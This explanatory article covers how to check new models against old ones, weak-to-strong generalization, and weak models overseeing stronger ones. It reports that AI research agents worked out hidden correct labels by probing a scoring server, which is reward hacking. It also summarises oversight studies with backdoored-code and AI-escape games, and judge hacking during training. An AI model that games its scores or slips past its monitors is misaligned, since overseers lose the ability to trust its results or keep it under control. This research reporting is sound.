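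These programs were far more independent of one another than a network is of the table it was trained on. If the table and the network voted alongside a third system, they would usually outvote it, even when only the third system was right.

### Settling disagreements with a third source

When the old and new systems disagree, a third source, such as an expert, a detailed simulation or a measurement of what actually happened, is more useful than the old system for judging which is right. Suppose the two systems disagree on 10,000 of a million inputs. According to this source, the replacement is right on 6,000 of them, the old system on 3,000 and neither on 1,000. The replacement therefore makes 3,000 fewer errors, however many mistakes the two share on the other 990,000 inputs.

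Engineers can tell which system is better by judging only the inputs on which the two disagree. To learn how good either one is, they also have to check a random sample of the inputs on which the two agree. If they find no errors in 300 such checks, the $3/n$ limit for random tests puts the rate of shared errors among those inputs below about 1%.

### Requiring agreement only in some places

Engineers can also require agreement only on a set of inputs $T$ where they have separate grounds for trusting the old system:

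$$N(x)=R(x)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ in } T.$$

For ACAS Xu, engineers can use the exact diagrams to list every state that violates property 7. If they accept the property, they could remove those states from $T$ and require only that the network not give a strong turn there. This constrains the network less in those states, so removing too many would defeat the purpose of having a reference system.

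Changing the model or the penalties and recalculating the whole table is safer than correcting only the bad entries. The table's costs assume that the system will follow its own advisories later in the encounter, so if engineers change one advisory, the costs in earlier states that lead to it may no longer be right. Julian and Kochenderfer took this approach when they made HorizontalCAS alert more often.

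### One-sided bounds

Sometimes an error matters much more in one direction. If a system underestimates how far an aircraft needs to brake, the aircraft could run off the end of the runway. An overestimate might rule out a runway that was long enough, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. The specification can then be

$$N(x)\ge R(x)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ in } X.$$

Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, showed how to train a network that provably meets this requirement. They assume that the reference function never decreases when an input increases. Braking distance, for example, never decreases as speed rises. They give the network the same property by using only non-negative weights and suitable activation functions.

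They then divide the inputs into boxes. Let $a$ be the corner of a box where every input is lowest and $b$ the corner where every input is highest. If the network's output at $a$ is at least the reference value at $b$, then for any $x$ in the box,

$$N(x)\ge N(a)\ge R(b)\ge R(x).$$

Suppose an aircraft needs 900 metres to stop from 60 metres per second and 960 metres from 62. The network must output at least 960 for a speed of 60, so that it can't underestimate the distance for any speed between 60 and 62. Checking one corner of each box therefore covers the whole range.

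The guarantee can make the estimates much worse. The researchers tested the method on a six-input aircraft function that the 2021 paper doesn't name. The same results appear in a talk about braking distance, *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022).

| Network | Typical error (root mean square) | Share of test points not underestimated | Proof |
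|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.3 | 65.1% | No |
| Ordinary training, with 300 added to every target | 302.6 | 100% | No |
| Guaranteed overestimate, using a regular grid | 309.3 | 100% | Yes |

The error rises by a factor of more than 90, although Gauffriau and colleagues call the results acceptable for the application. Most of the error comes from the size of the boxes, because the reference values at opposite corners of a box differ by 262.7 on average. Halving the spacing would reduce that gap, but with six inputs it would multiply the number of boxes by 64.

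Ducoffe also describes a weaker guarantee that needs no assumption about the shape of the function. Engineers add a fixed amount to every output of a trained network, then test it on fresh random inputs. In one braking-distance test, the unshifted network underestimated about 55% of the time. The best shifted network was guaranteed, with extremely high confidence, to underestimate on at most 0.04% of inputs, and its typical error was only about four times larger than the unshifted network's. But the 0.04% applies to inputs drawn in the same way as the test data, so underestimates could be more common at an airport with unusual conditions.

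Neither method corrects the reference function. If the reference underestimates a braking distance by 50 metres, a network whose estimate is 20 metres longer is still 30 metres short. The extra margin protects against an error in the reference only when the margin is larger than the error.

A one-sided rule for ACAS Xu could forbid "clear of conflict" wherever the table advises a turn and allow extra turns elsewhere. That would prevent missed alerts, but an extra turn can cause a collision, as in one of Bak and Tran's cases.

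### When a better system gets some answers worse

Developers often replace a system precisely because it makes mistakes. Here is an invented example in which the new model raises accuracy from 90% to 93% on 1,000 questions:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| **Old model wrong** | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| **Total** | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

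The new model fixes 70 mistakes and makes 40 new ones. Each of the 40 is a *negative flip*, an input that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. They make up 4% of all questions, or 4.4% of those the old model got right. Some studies report the first percentage and others the second, so it is important to check which one a study uses.

Better accuracy doesn't require any negative flips. A model that kept all 900 right answers and fixed 30 mistakes would also reach 93%.

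New errors can do more harm than old ones, because people and software have adapted to the old ones. In 2019, Bansal and colleagues argued that an update can make a person and an AI system perform worse together even if the AI becomes more accurate. For example, a doctor who has learned to double-check a system's readings for older patients may not notice that it now makes mistakes with younger ones. The researchers proposed adding a penalty during training for errors on examples that the old model got right.

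### Reducing negative flips

Yan, Xiong and colleagues took a related approach in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which trains the new model partly to imitate the old one. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes one version of their loss. In simplified form, the loss on an input $x$ is

$$\ell(x)=\ell_{\text{labels}}(x)+\bigl(\alpha+\beta\,c(x)\bigr)\,\lVert f_{\text{new}}(x)-f_{\text{old}}(x)\rVert^2,$$

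where $f$ gives a model's raw scores and $c(x)$ is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=5$, departing from a right answer costs six times as much as departing equally far from a wrong one. With $\alpha=0$, the new model imitates the old one only where the old one was right.

The method reduces negative flips, but *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* points out that it doesn't protect robustness. An updated model could classify an ordinary image correctly and still be fooled by a tampered version that the old model got right.

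*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) reports that Xie and colleagues set a maximum rate of negative flips and train for accuracy within that limit, which they approximate with a distillation term. Developers can also reduce flips by combining several new models, so that one model's odd mistakes matter less, but they then have to run all of them. *RAGFlip* (2026) describes another method, from Schumann and colleagues (2024), which blends the weights of the old and new models. This suits an update that starts from the old weights, not a replacement with a different design.

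For language models, Apple's MUSCLE (2024) trains a *compatibility adapter*, a small added component that helps the new model keep the old one's correct answers. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) focuses on how far the right answer outscores the others. If an update shrinks that lead, a slight shift in scores can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

An update that teaches a model to decline questions it can't answer may also make it decline some that it used to get right. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* keeps the original answering model and adds a veto. It sets the veto's threshold by measuring how many right answers the veto would block on a separate set of images.

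### Sending some questions back to the old model

If the old model is still available, developers can use it for questions where the new one is likely to do worse. In the invented example, sending 100 random questions to the old model would avoid about four negative flips but lose about seven improvements. The method therefore helps only if it selects negative flips at a rate well above chance.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs of negative flips in six updates of openly available language models. The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions. On harder mathematics and programming, measures of how far the old and new models' probabilities differed often added useful information. No single measure was best for every task and update.

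Confidence looked much better at identifying negative flips when the researchers considered only questions that the old model had got right. On a broad multiple-choice test, it then ranked a negative flip as riskier than another question 82–85% of the time, where chance is 50%. With all questions included, this fell to 59–63%. One likely reason is that the new model is also unsure about questions that both models get wrong, and sending those back to the old model doesn't help. The lower figures matter in use because nobody knows in advance which questions the old model would get right.

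Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model in three cases. Only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points on a programming test, or about three more correct answers out of 164. They chose the warning sign after seeing the results, but a developer would have to choose it beforehand.

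## What does a weaker model specify for a stronger one trained on it?

Developers sometimes train a strong model on a weaker model's answers, because correct answers are scarce or nobody can supply them. Those answers can't be a full specification, because the strong model can improve on them only by disagreeing with some. But disagreement alone doesn't show which model is right.

If a weak model gets 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions right and the student answers 20% of them differently, the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

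### The 2023 experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested which way such disagreements go. They worked at OpenAI and wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, so they put a small language model in the place of the people. For each task, they did three things:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels (fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text). The small model then labelled new examples, which gave the *weak labels*.
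2. They fine-tuned a larger model on the weak labels alone.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision.

*Weak-to-strong generalization* means that the student in step 2 becomes more accurate than the labels it learned from. Burns and colleagues measured it by the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak}}.$$

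If the weak model scores 60%, the student 72% and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is $(72-60)/(80-60)=60\%$. If this student disagrees with its teacher on 20 of every 100 questions, it must be right on 16 of those 20 and wrong on 4, so even a good result includes some negative flips.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the computing power used to train them spanned seven orders of magnitude. They performed three kinds of task: answering 22 sets of language questions converted to yes-or-no form, finding the best move in chess puzzles, and predicting which of two chatbot responses a person preferred. Developers use models trained on the preference task, called reward models, to train chatbots.

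| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | Letting the student overrule its labels |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, sometimes above 40% when the teacher was nearly as strong | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last |
| Human preferences | About 10%, almost never above 20% | First training the student on the text of the responses, which added 10–20 points |

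Larger students recovered more of the gap on language questions but less on chess. When the teacher was much weaker, chess students trained on its labels sometimes solved fewer puzzles than the same model with no puzzle training. This drop may not show up in PGR, which compares the student with its teacher and not with the student's own starting point.

### Letting the student overrule its labels

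Burns and colleagues think the strong model already has most of the relevant knowledge. On this view, the weak labels mainly indicate which task to do, and the strong model can do it better than the weak model that produced the labels.

The student still copies some mistakes. Its agreement with the teacher was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy. If a teacher is right on 60% of questions and the student agrees with it on 75%, they must share a wrong answer on at least 15%. When the gap between the models was large, longer training made the copying worse, and the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data.

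To discourage copying, the researchers added a *confidence term* to the loss. Let $w$ be the weak model's probability that the answer is "yes", and let $s$ be 1 if the student currently leans towards "yes" and 0 if it leans towards "no". Training then pulls the student towards

$$(1-\alpha)\,w+\alpha\,s.$$

Suppose the weak model gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student leans towards "yes". With $\alpha=0$, the target is 30%, so training pushes the student to change its answer. With $\alpha=0.5$, the target is 65%, so the student can keep its answer.

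Once $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, the student's own answer makes up at least half of the target, whatever the label. The weak labels therefore have most of their influence early in training. Burns and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They also set the threshold between "yes" and "no" so that half of each batch counted as "yes". They could do this because they had balanced the datasets, but someone with an unfamiliar task might not know the right proportion.

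With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence term raised the median PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly hurt smaller students. The term also doesn't distinguish between a student's correct and incorrect confident answers.

### Mistakes that are easy to copy

Two sets of weak labels can have the same accuracy and produce very different students. Suppose 40% of the labels are wrong. If the mistakes are random, no rule predicts them, and a student with enough data can still learn the pattern behind the correct labels. If the wrong labels are the ones on the longest 40% of questions, a student can fit every label by learning to give the wrong answer to long questions.

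Burns and colleagues confirmed this in simple tests. Students trained on labels with random mistakes became much more accurate than the labels. Students with access to everything the weak model used could reproduce its mistakes, and they improved very little.

They then made copying trivial by adding a sentence with the weak model's answer to each question. The average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence term.

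The researchers give two reasons why their experiment may be easier than the problem they care about. One is that the stronger models in the experiment had no practice at predicting what smaller models would say. Language models do learn from text that people wrote, so a very capable model may be excellent at predicting what a person would say, including the mistakes.

The other difference is that the GPT-4 models had probably read good human answers to similar questions beforehand. A model with abilities beyond any person's won't have read examples of them, and those abilities may be harder to bring out. To test this, Burns and colleagues used an old image classifier, AlexNet, to label photographs for a newer network that had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of the test photographs, the student on 64.2% and a copy of the student trained on correct labels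 on 74.9%, a PGR of about 42%. A student can therefore outperform its teacher without having seen labelled answers beforehand, at least at recognizing objects in photographs.

### Later results

The basic effect has been replicated in other models. EleutherAI, a research group that works on openly available models, used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 8 billion. The student outperformed its teacher on all 21 language datasets that left room for improvement. Adding the confidence term gave better results than ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but the average benefit was small enough that it could be due to chance. The term also did little for models of about this size in the original experiment.

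*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) extends the effect to tasks that take a series of actions. Strong models trained on a weak model's attempts consistently did better than the weak model.

The effect is less dependable when the student's training examples differ from the cases it is later used on. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that ordinary training often left the student worse than its teachers under these conditions. Their remedy uses several teachers and adjusts the weight given to each during training.

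Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) warn in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* that throwing out wrong labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions, which leaves the student poorly prepared for hard ones. They improved both the labels and the questions, and reached a PGR of up to 100% for some models in mathematics.

Several compatible explanations of the effect have appeared. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes it to complementary knowledge. A student with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% accuracy and reach 75%, because each has knowledge the other lacks. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved for simple models that a student can learn the easy features of a task from its teacher and supply the hard ones from its earlier training.

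Theory also suggests a limit to how much the student can improve. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyzed a simplified model in which earlier training gives the student a good starting point. In this model, the student improves at first, then stops at a level set by the teacher's bias. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a different framework, where training on weak labels doesn't lead to the correct function even with unlimited data.

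AI agents achieved the highest score on a difficult version of the problem. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes work at Anthropic on predicting which chatbot responses people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, while nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days.

Wen and colleagues then tested two of the agents' methods on other tasks. One worked for both mathematics and programming, but the other worked only for mathematics. They also tried one of the agents' best methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

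### When disagreement guarantees improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found conditions under which a student that disagrees with its labels must be better than they are. Their result is for models that predict a number, such as how well a chemical dissolves. They measure the distance between two functions by the average squared difference,

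$$d(f,g)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x)-g(x))^2\bigr].$$

Let $T$ be the correct function, $W$ the weak model, $S$ the trained student and $C$ the set of all functions the student could learn. The distance $d(S,W)$ between the student and its labels is the *misfit*. Charikar and colleagues assume that:

- $C$ contains $T$;
- $C$ is *convex*, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in $C$ is also in $C$;
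- training finds the function in $C$ closest to the weak labels.

To compare the errors, write $T-W$ as $(T-S)+(S-W)$ and square it:

$$d(W,T)=d(S,T)+d(S,W)+2m,\qquad m=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(T(x)-S(x))(S(x)-W(x))\bigr].$$

The next step is to show that $m$ can't be negative. Move a small fraction $t$ of the way from $S$ towards $T$. The new function is a weighted average of $S$ and $T$, so it is still in $C$. Since $S$ was already the closest function to $W$, the move can't bring it any closer:

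$$0\le d\bigl(S+t(T-S),\,W\bigr)-d(S,W)=2tm+t^2\,d(S,T).$$

Dividing by $t$ and letting $t$ shrink to zero gives $m\ge0$. Dropping $2m$ from the first equation then leaves

$$d(S,T)\le d(W,T)-d(S,W).$$

The student's error is at most the weak model's error minus the misfit. If the weak model's error is 0.25 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.15.

A small example shows where the improvement comes from. Suppose $x$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the correct answer is $x$, and the weak model gives $1.3x+0.4$. The weak model's average squared error is $0.3^2+0.4^2=0.25$. The student can learn only functions of the form $ax$, and the closest one to the weak labels is $1.3x$. The student can't represent the added 0.4, so it avoids that mistake, but it copies the wrong slope. Its misfit to the weak labels is 0.16, and its error is 0.09.

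If the student could also learn an added constant, it would reproduce $1.3x+0.4$ exactly. The misfit would be zero and the student's error would be 0.25, the same as the weak model's. The inequality would still hold, but it would not imply any improvement. A more flexible student can therefore gain less from the same labels.

### Why misfit can't serve as a check

The guarantee depends on $C$ containing the correct function. Here are the same weak labels, $1.3x+0.4$, and the same student, $1.3x$, with two possible correct answers:

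| Correct answer | Misfit | Weak model's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| $x+0.4$ | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

In the second row, the added 0.4 was correct, and the student's output left it out. Both rows have the same weak labels and the same student outputs, so no calculation from those data alone can determine whether training helped.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, proved a more general version. For students like this one, the improvement over the teacher equals the part of the teacher's error that the student can't represent, minus the part of the correct function that the student can't represent. The second part can't be calculated without knowing the correct function. They constructed two situations with identical unlabelled data in which the same student is better than its teacher in one and worse in the other. In at least one of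 the two, any method that uses no correct labels will misjudge which model is better at least half the time.

Charikar and colleagues deliberately produced the harmful case by making the larger network the teacher and the smaller one the student. The misfit then matched the student's *loss* of accuracy. The same thing happened with the smaller network as teacher when both networks had little data for their initial training, because the larger network learned less from it and so was the weaker model despite its size.

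In Charikar and colleagues' main experiments, the misfit predicted the improvement well. It also helped them choose between students on a chemical dataset called Lipop, where they trained one student from each of eight weak models and ranked the students by weak error minus misfit. The student with the lowest figure had the lowest true error. However, each student's true error was above its own figure, by 0.04 to 0.17, so the inequality didn't hold exactly for any of them. They allow for this with a second theorem, which adds error terms for limited data and for a correct function slightly outside $C$. Ranking the students this way also requires the weak models' true errors, which nobody can calculate without correct labels.

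The set $C$ is convex if developers train only a language model's last layer, but generally not if they adjust all the weights, as Burns and colleagues did. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the inequality to classification. It also weakens the convexity requirement by letting the student average several models, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows. Applying the result still requires knowing what the student can represent.

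### Chess engines as teachers

In chess, there is an easy way to find out whether a student has overtaken its teacher: they can play each other.

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, searches through possible moves and uses a small neural network to evaluate the positions it reaches. In Stockfish 16, that network had learned from the evaluations of an earlier Stockfish, which relied on handwritten rules of thumb. The developers could test whether the program won more games with the network than without it, so they didn't have to treat the earlier evaluations as correct.

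In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks at Google DeepMind to play chess without search. They had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates and plays the move it predicts is most likely to win.

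Ruoss and colleagues could measure both how often the network chose Stockfish's preferred move (its agreement rate) and its results in games (summarized as an Elo rating). A move that Stockfish wouldn't have played lowers the agreement rate, but it changes the Elo rating only if it affects the result of a game.

The network was weaker than its teacher. In a tournament between programs, the network's rating was 2299 and the teacher's was 2711. By the standard Elo formula, a player with that deficit should score about 9% against the stronger one. The network also reached 2895 in fast online games against people, but that rating isn't directly comparable to the teacher's, which came from games against other programs. In online games against programs, the network's rating was only 2299.

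*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) points out that Ruoss and colleagues were trying to distil a search-based program, not to build the strongest possible player. Leela Chess Zero, another leading program, learned by playing against itself, without an engine as a teacher. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, on a different scale from the tournament's. Both programs search, so the ratings don't isolate the quality of their networks, but they do rank two programs with very different training by a standard that neither kind of training defined.

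### What can replace the result of a game?

Some other tasks have outcomes of this kind. A computer can run a program's tests or check a formal proof, and a weather forecast turns out right or wrong the next day. For most of the questions in the 2023 experiment, the only standard was a set of correct labels. Burns and colleagues used those labels to calculate every PGR and consulted them many times while developing their methods, though they set aside their largest model and about half of the language tasks until the end.

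The AI agents at Anthropic relied on correct labels even more heavily. They could make unlimited submissions to a server that held the labels and returned a PGR score. Some agents worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues concluded that researchers should test such methods on entirely separate datasets.

People can often correctly label a small sample of the questions on which a student and its teacher disagree. If the two models disagree on 20% of a large set of yes-or-no questions, and an expert finds the student right on 80 of 100 disagreements chosen at random, the student's estimated improvement in accuracy over the teacher is $20\%\times(0.8-0.2)=12$ percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. This works only if the expert is reliable on the questions where the models disagree, which may be the hardest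 ones.

A small set of correct labels can also improve the training. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes using such a set to train a separate network that predicts which of the weaker model's labels are reliable, then training the student only on those. On general knowledge, mathematics and chess puzzles, these students did about as well as students trained on correct labels.

Burns and colleagues suggest looking for signs of success that can be checked without correct labels, such as whether the student gives consistent answers to related questions. If the answers are inconsistent, at least one must be wrong. But a student can also be consistently wrong, for example by answering every question as its teacher would.

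Another option is to check the student on easier questions, where people know the answers, and assume that it does equally well on harder ones. That assumption may be unsafe. When Burns and colleagues trained models on the correct moves for easy chess puzzles only, the models improved on the test puzzles overall, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than models with no puzzle training, and sometimes slightly worse.

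## Can a trusted weaker model check a more capable one?

After training a stronger model, developers can keep running the weaker one beside it. They can use the weaker model's answers as a reference on tasks it does well, or have it judge the stronger model's work. They can also treat the weaker model's behaviour as a baseline and look for anything the stronger model does differently.

Each of these jobs calls for a different kind of trust. Engineers trust the ACAS Xu table because they know how the designers calculated it and can look up every entry. Nobody can check a language model in this way, so trust in it has to come from evidence about the particular job. For reference answers, the evidence is the model's accuracy on similar questions with known answers. A judge also has to recognize a wrong answer that a more capable model has made look right. A baseline model doesn't have to be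 right, but people must have used it long enough to know its faults. Developers may also trust a weaker model not to cause certain kinds of harm because it lacks the skill, but this doesn't show that its answers are correct.

### Disagreement as an alarm

The simplest check is to give both models the same task and raise an alarm whenever their answers differ. Suppose that on 10,000 yes-or-no questions, the strong model makes 500 errors and the weak one makes 2,000.

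If the weak model makes the same 500 errors as the strong one, the two disagree only on the weak model's other 1,500 errors. Each disagreement raises an alarm, so there are 1,500 alarms, none caused by an error of the strong model. If their errors never overlap, there are 2,500 alarms, and the strong model's errors cause 500 of them.

Most pairs of models fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the overlap. If the models' error rates are $e_S$ and $e_W$ and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the share of questions that both get wrong is

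$$b=e_S\,e_W+\rho\sqrt{e_S(1-e_S)\,e_W(1-e_W)}.$$

When a question has only two possible answers, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. An alarm that sounds when the models disagree therefore catches the strong model's errors on $e_S-b$ of all questions and sounds on $e_S+e_W-2b$ of them, where $e_S$ and $e_W$ are the strong and weak models' error rates and $b$ is the fraction of questions both get wrong.

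| Errors of the two models | Alarms | Real errors among them | Errors found by checking as many random questions | Error rate where the models agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weak model makes all of the strong model's errors | 1,500 | 0 | 75 | 5.9% |
| Correlation of 0.25 | 1,864 | 182 | 93 | 3.9% |
| Independent | 2,300 | 400 | 115 | 1.3% |
| No overlap | 2,500 | 500 | 125 | 0% |

In the first row, the alarm finds fewer errors than checking 1,500 random questions, which would find about 75. With a correlation of 0.25, about 90% of the alarms are false, and the error rate falls only from 5% overall to 3.9% when the models agree.

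A person or another source still has to settle each alarm. Accepting the weak model's answer every time would cut accuracy from 95% to 80%.

### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, separately written programs often failed on the same inputs. Language models have more in common than those programs did, because many of them learned from much of the same text.

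*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choices would match a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, tested mostly on ten-option questions, the figure was 42% against an expected 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture.

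The alarm is somewhat more useful when questions have more than two answer options. In the second row of the table above, both models are wrong on 318 questions. If those questions had four options and the models chose the same wrong one 60% of the time, they would disagree on the other 40%, so about 127 of the 318 would set off the alarm.

Kim and colleagues also tested using one model's answers as the answer key for another. This overstated the accuracy of models that were less accurate than the one supplying the key, because shared mistakes counted as correct. It understated the accuracy of better models, because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the key was wrong. In the second row of the table, the strong model would score 81% against the weak model's answers, although its true accuracy is 95%.

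*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. If two models agree on a share $c_{\text{obs}}$ of questions, and independent models with the same accuracies would agree on a share $c_{\text{exp}}$, their similarity is

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. (The full version uses the models' probabilities as well as their top answers.)

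The researchers had nine models judge written answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for the accuracy of the models being judged. One Qwen model with 72 billion parameters marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. Across 130 models, mistakes also became more similar as accuracy rose, even between models from different developers.

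A common remedy is to use a checker from another developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 openly available models, which judged whether claims were true. They measured *false agreement*, the share of false claims that both models in a pair accept. In one version of the test, using a checker from a different model family lowered the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

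A checker's accuracy often matters more than whether it comes from a different developer. In the example with a correlation of 0.25, suppose the weak model's error rate falls from 20% to 10%. The alarm then catches 287 of the strong model's errors instead of 182, and total alarms fall from 1,864 to about 1,070. A more accurate checker may also share more errors with the strong model, but even if the correlation rose to 0.36, the alarm would still catch about 215.

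Adding more models doesn't necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority often chose a different answer.

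### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that reveals some shared errors even when nobody knows the right answers. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", and ask the models about each claim separately. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error, because one of the claims is false.

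The check misses models that are consistently wrong. Suppose two models accept the same false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. If both also accept the true claim in six of those pairs, the check finds six shared errors. In some or all of the other four, a model has swapped true and false, which the check can't distinguish from a correct answer. In the experiments, the check found between 30% and 78% of the false agreements in the models' written answers.

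The researchers also read the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes while producing its answer. Simple classifiers trained on those numbers reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the classifiers were more accurate, not because their errors were less correlated.

### Weak models as judges

Checking an answer can be easier than finding one. A model that can't factor 8,051 can still multiply 83 by 97 to confirm another model's answer. A weaker model may therefore catch errors on questions it couldn't answer itself, provided the stronger model's explanation helps more than it misleads.

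Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this at Google DeepMind on nine sets of two-option questions, with 128 questions from each. Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the arguments, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models. The researchers compared three arrangements:

- In *debate*, two copies of the stronger model argue for opposite answers.
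- In *consultancy*, one copy argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can question it.
- In *direct answering*, the judge gets no help.

Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. Debate also beat direct answering when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, except with the weakest judge. Giving the judge the article worked better still. When the debaters were more capable than the judge but had the same information, debate helped the middling judges slightly or not at all.

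The researchers also tested the consultant when it argued for the answer it would have given anyway, which is closer to real use because a model isn't normally told to defend a wrong answer. On questions without an article or image, the consultant chose correctly 84% of the time. A judge that always believed it would therefore be 84% accurate and catch none of its errors. The real judges behaved much like this, since the consultant persuaded them about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Judges caught many more wrong choices when a second model argued the other side, though they also rejected more right ones.

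### How oversight changes with the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's chances change as its opponent gets stronger. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it, and gave every model an Elo rating in each role. As in chess, the overseer's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two ratings:

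$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_{\text{opponent}}-E_{\text{overseer}})/400}}.$$

They then fitted lines relating these ratings to general ability, as measured by a public chatbot ranking. They used the lines to make estimates for an overseer 400 points below its opponent in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
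| Mafia | Identify the one hostile player in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping a company | 9.4% |

The baseline for the debate figure is 50%, because a judge that guesses is right half the time. In the backdoor game, stronger models won more often because more of their hidden faults worked; the faults that worked were no harder to spot than those of weaker models. The opponents were also instructed to play a role, so the results may not carry over to a model with its own reasons to deceive.

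Developers might bridge a large capability gap with a chain of models, in which each trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. Every step has to succeed. Suppose the gap is 400 points and each point of general ability adds one point both to a model's skill as overseer and to its skill as the model being checked. If the overseer has no advantage against an equally capable model, a single step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps of 200 points both succeed 6% of the time. If the task gives the overseer a 400-point advantage against an equal, one step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 58% and four steps 52%. A chain therefore helps only when the task already favours the overseer, and even then adding too many steps can lower the chance of success.

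### Training against a judge

These experiments used already trained models. If the judge's verdicts also serve as the reward, training repeatedly reinforces whatever outputs the judge accepts from the stronger model.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports on 12 combinations of a judge and a model in training. The judges accepted more answers as training went on in all 11 combinations with data on this, but accuracy on new questions didn't detectably improve. Training one model on correct answers instead of a judge's decisions raised its accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, so for that model the judge was the problem. Another model showed no clear gain even with correct answers.

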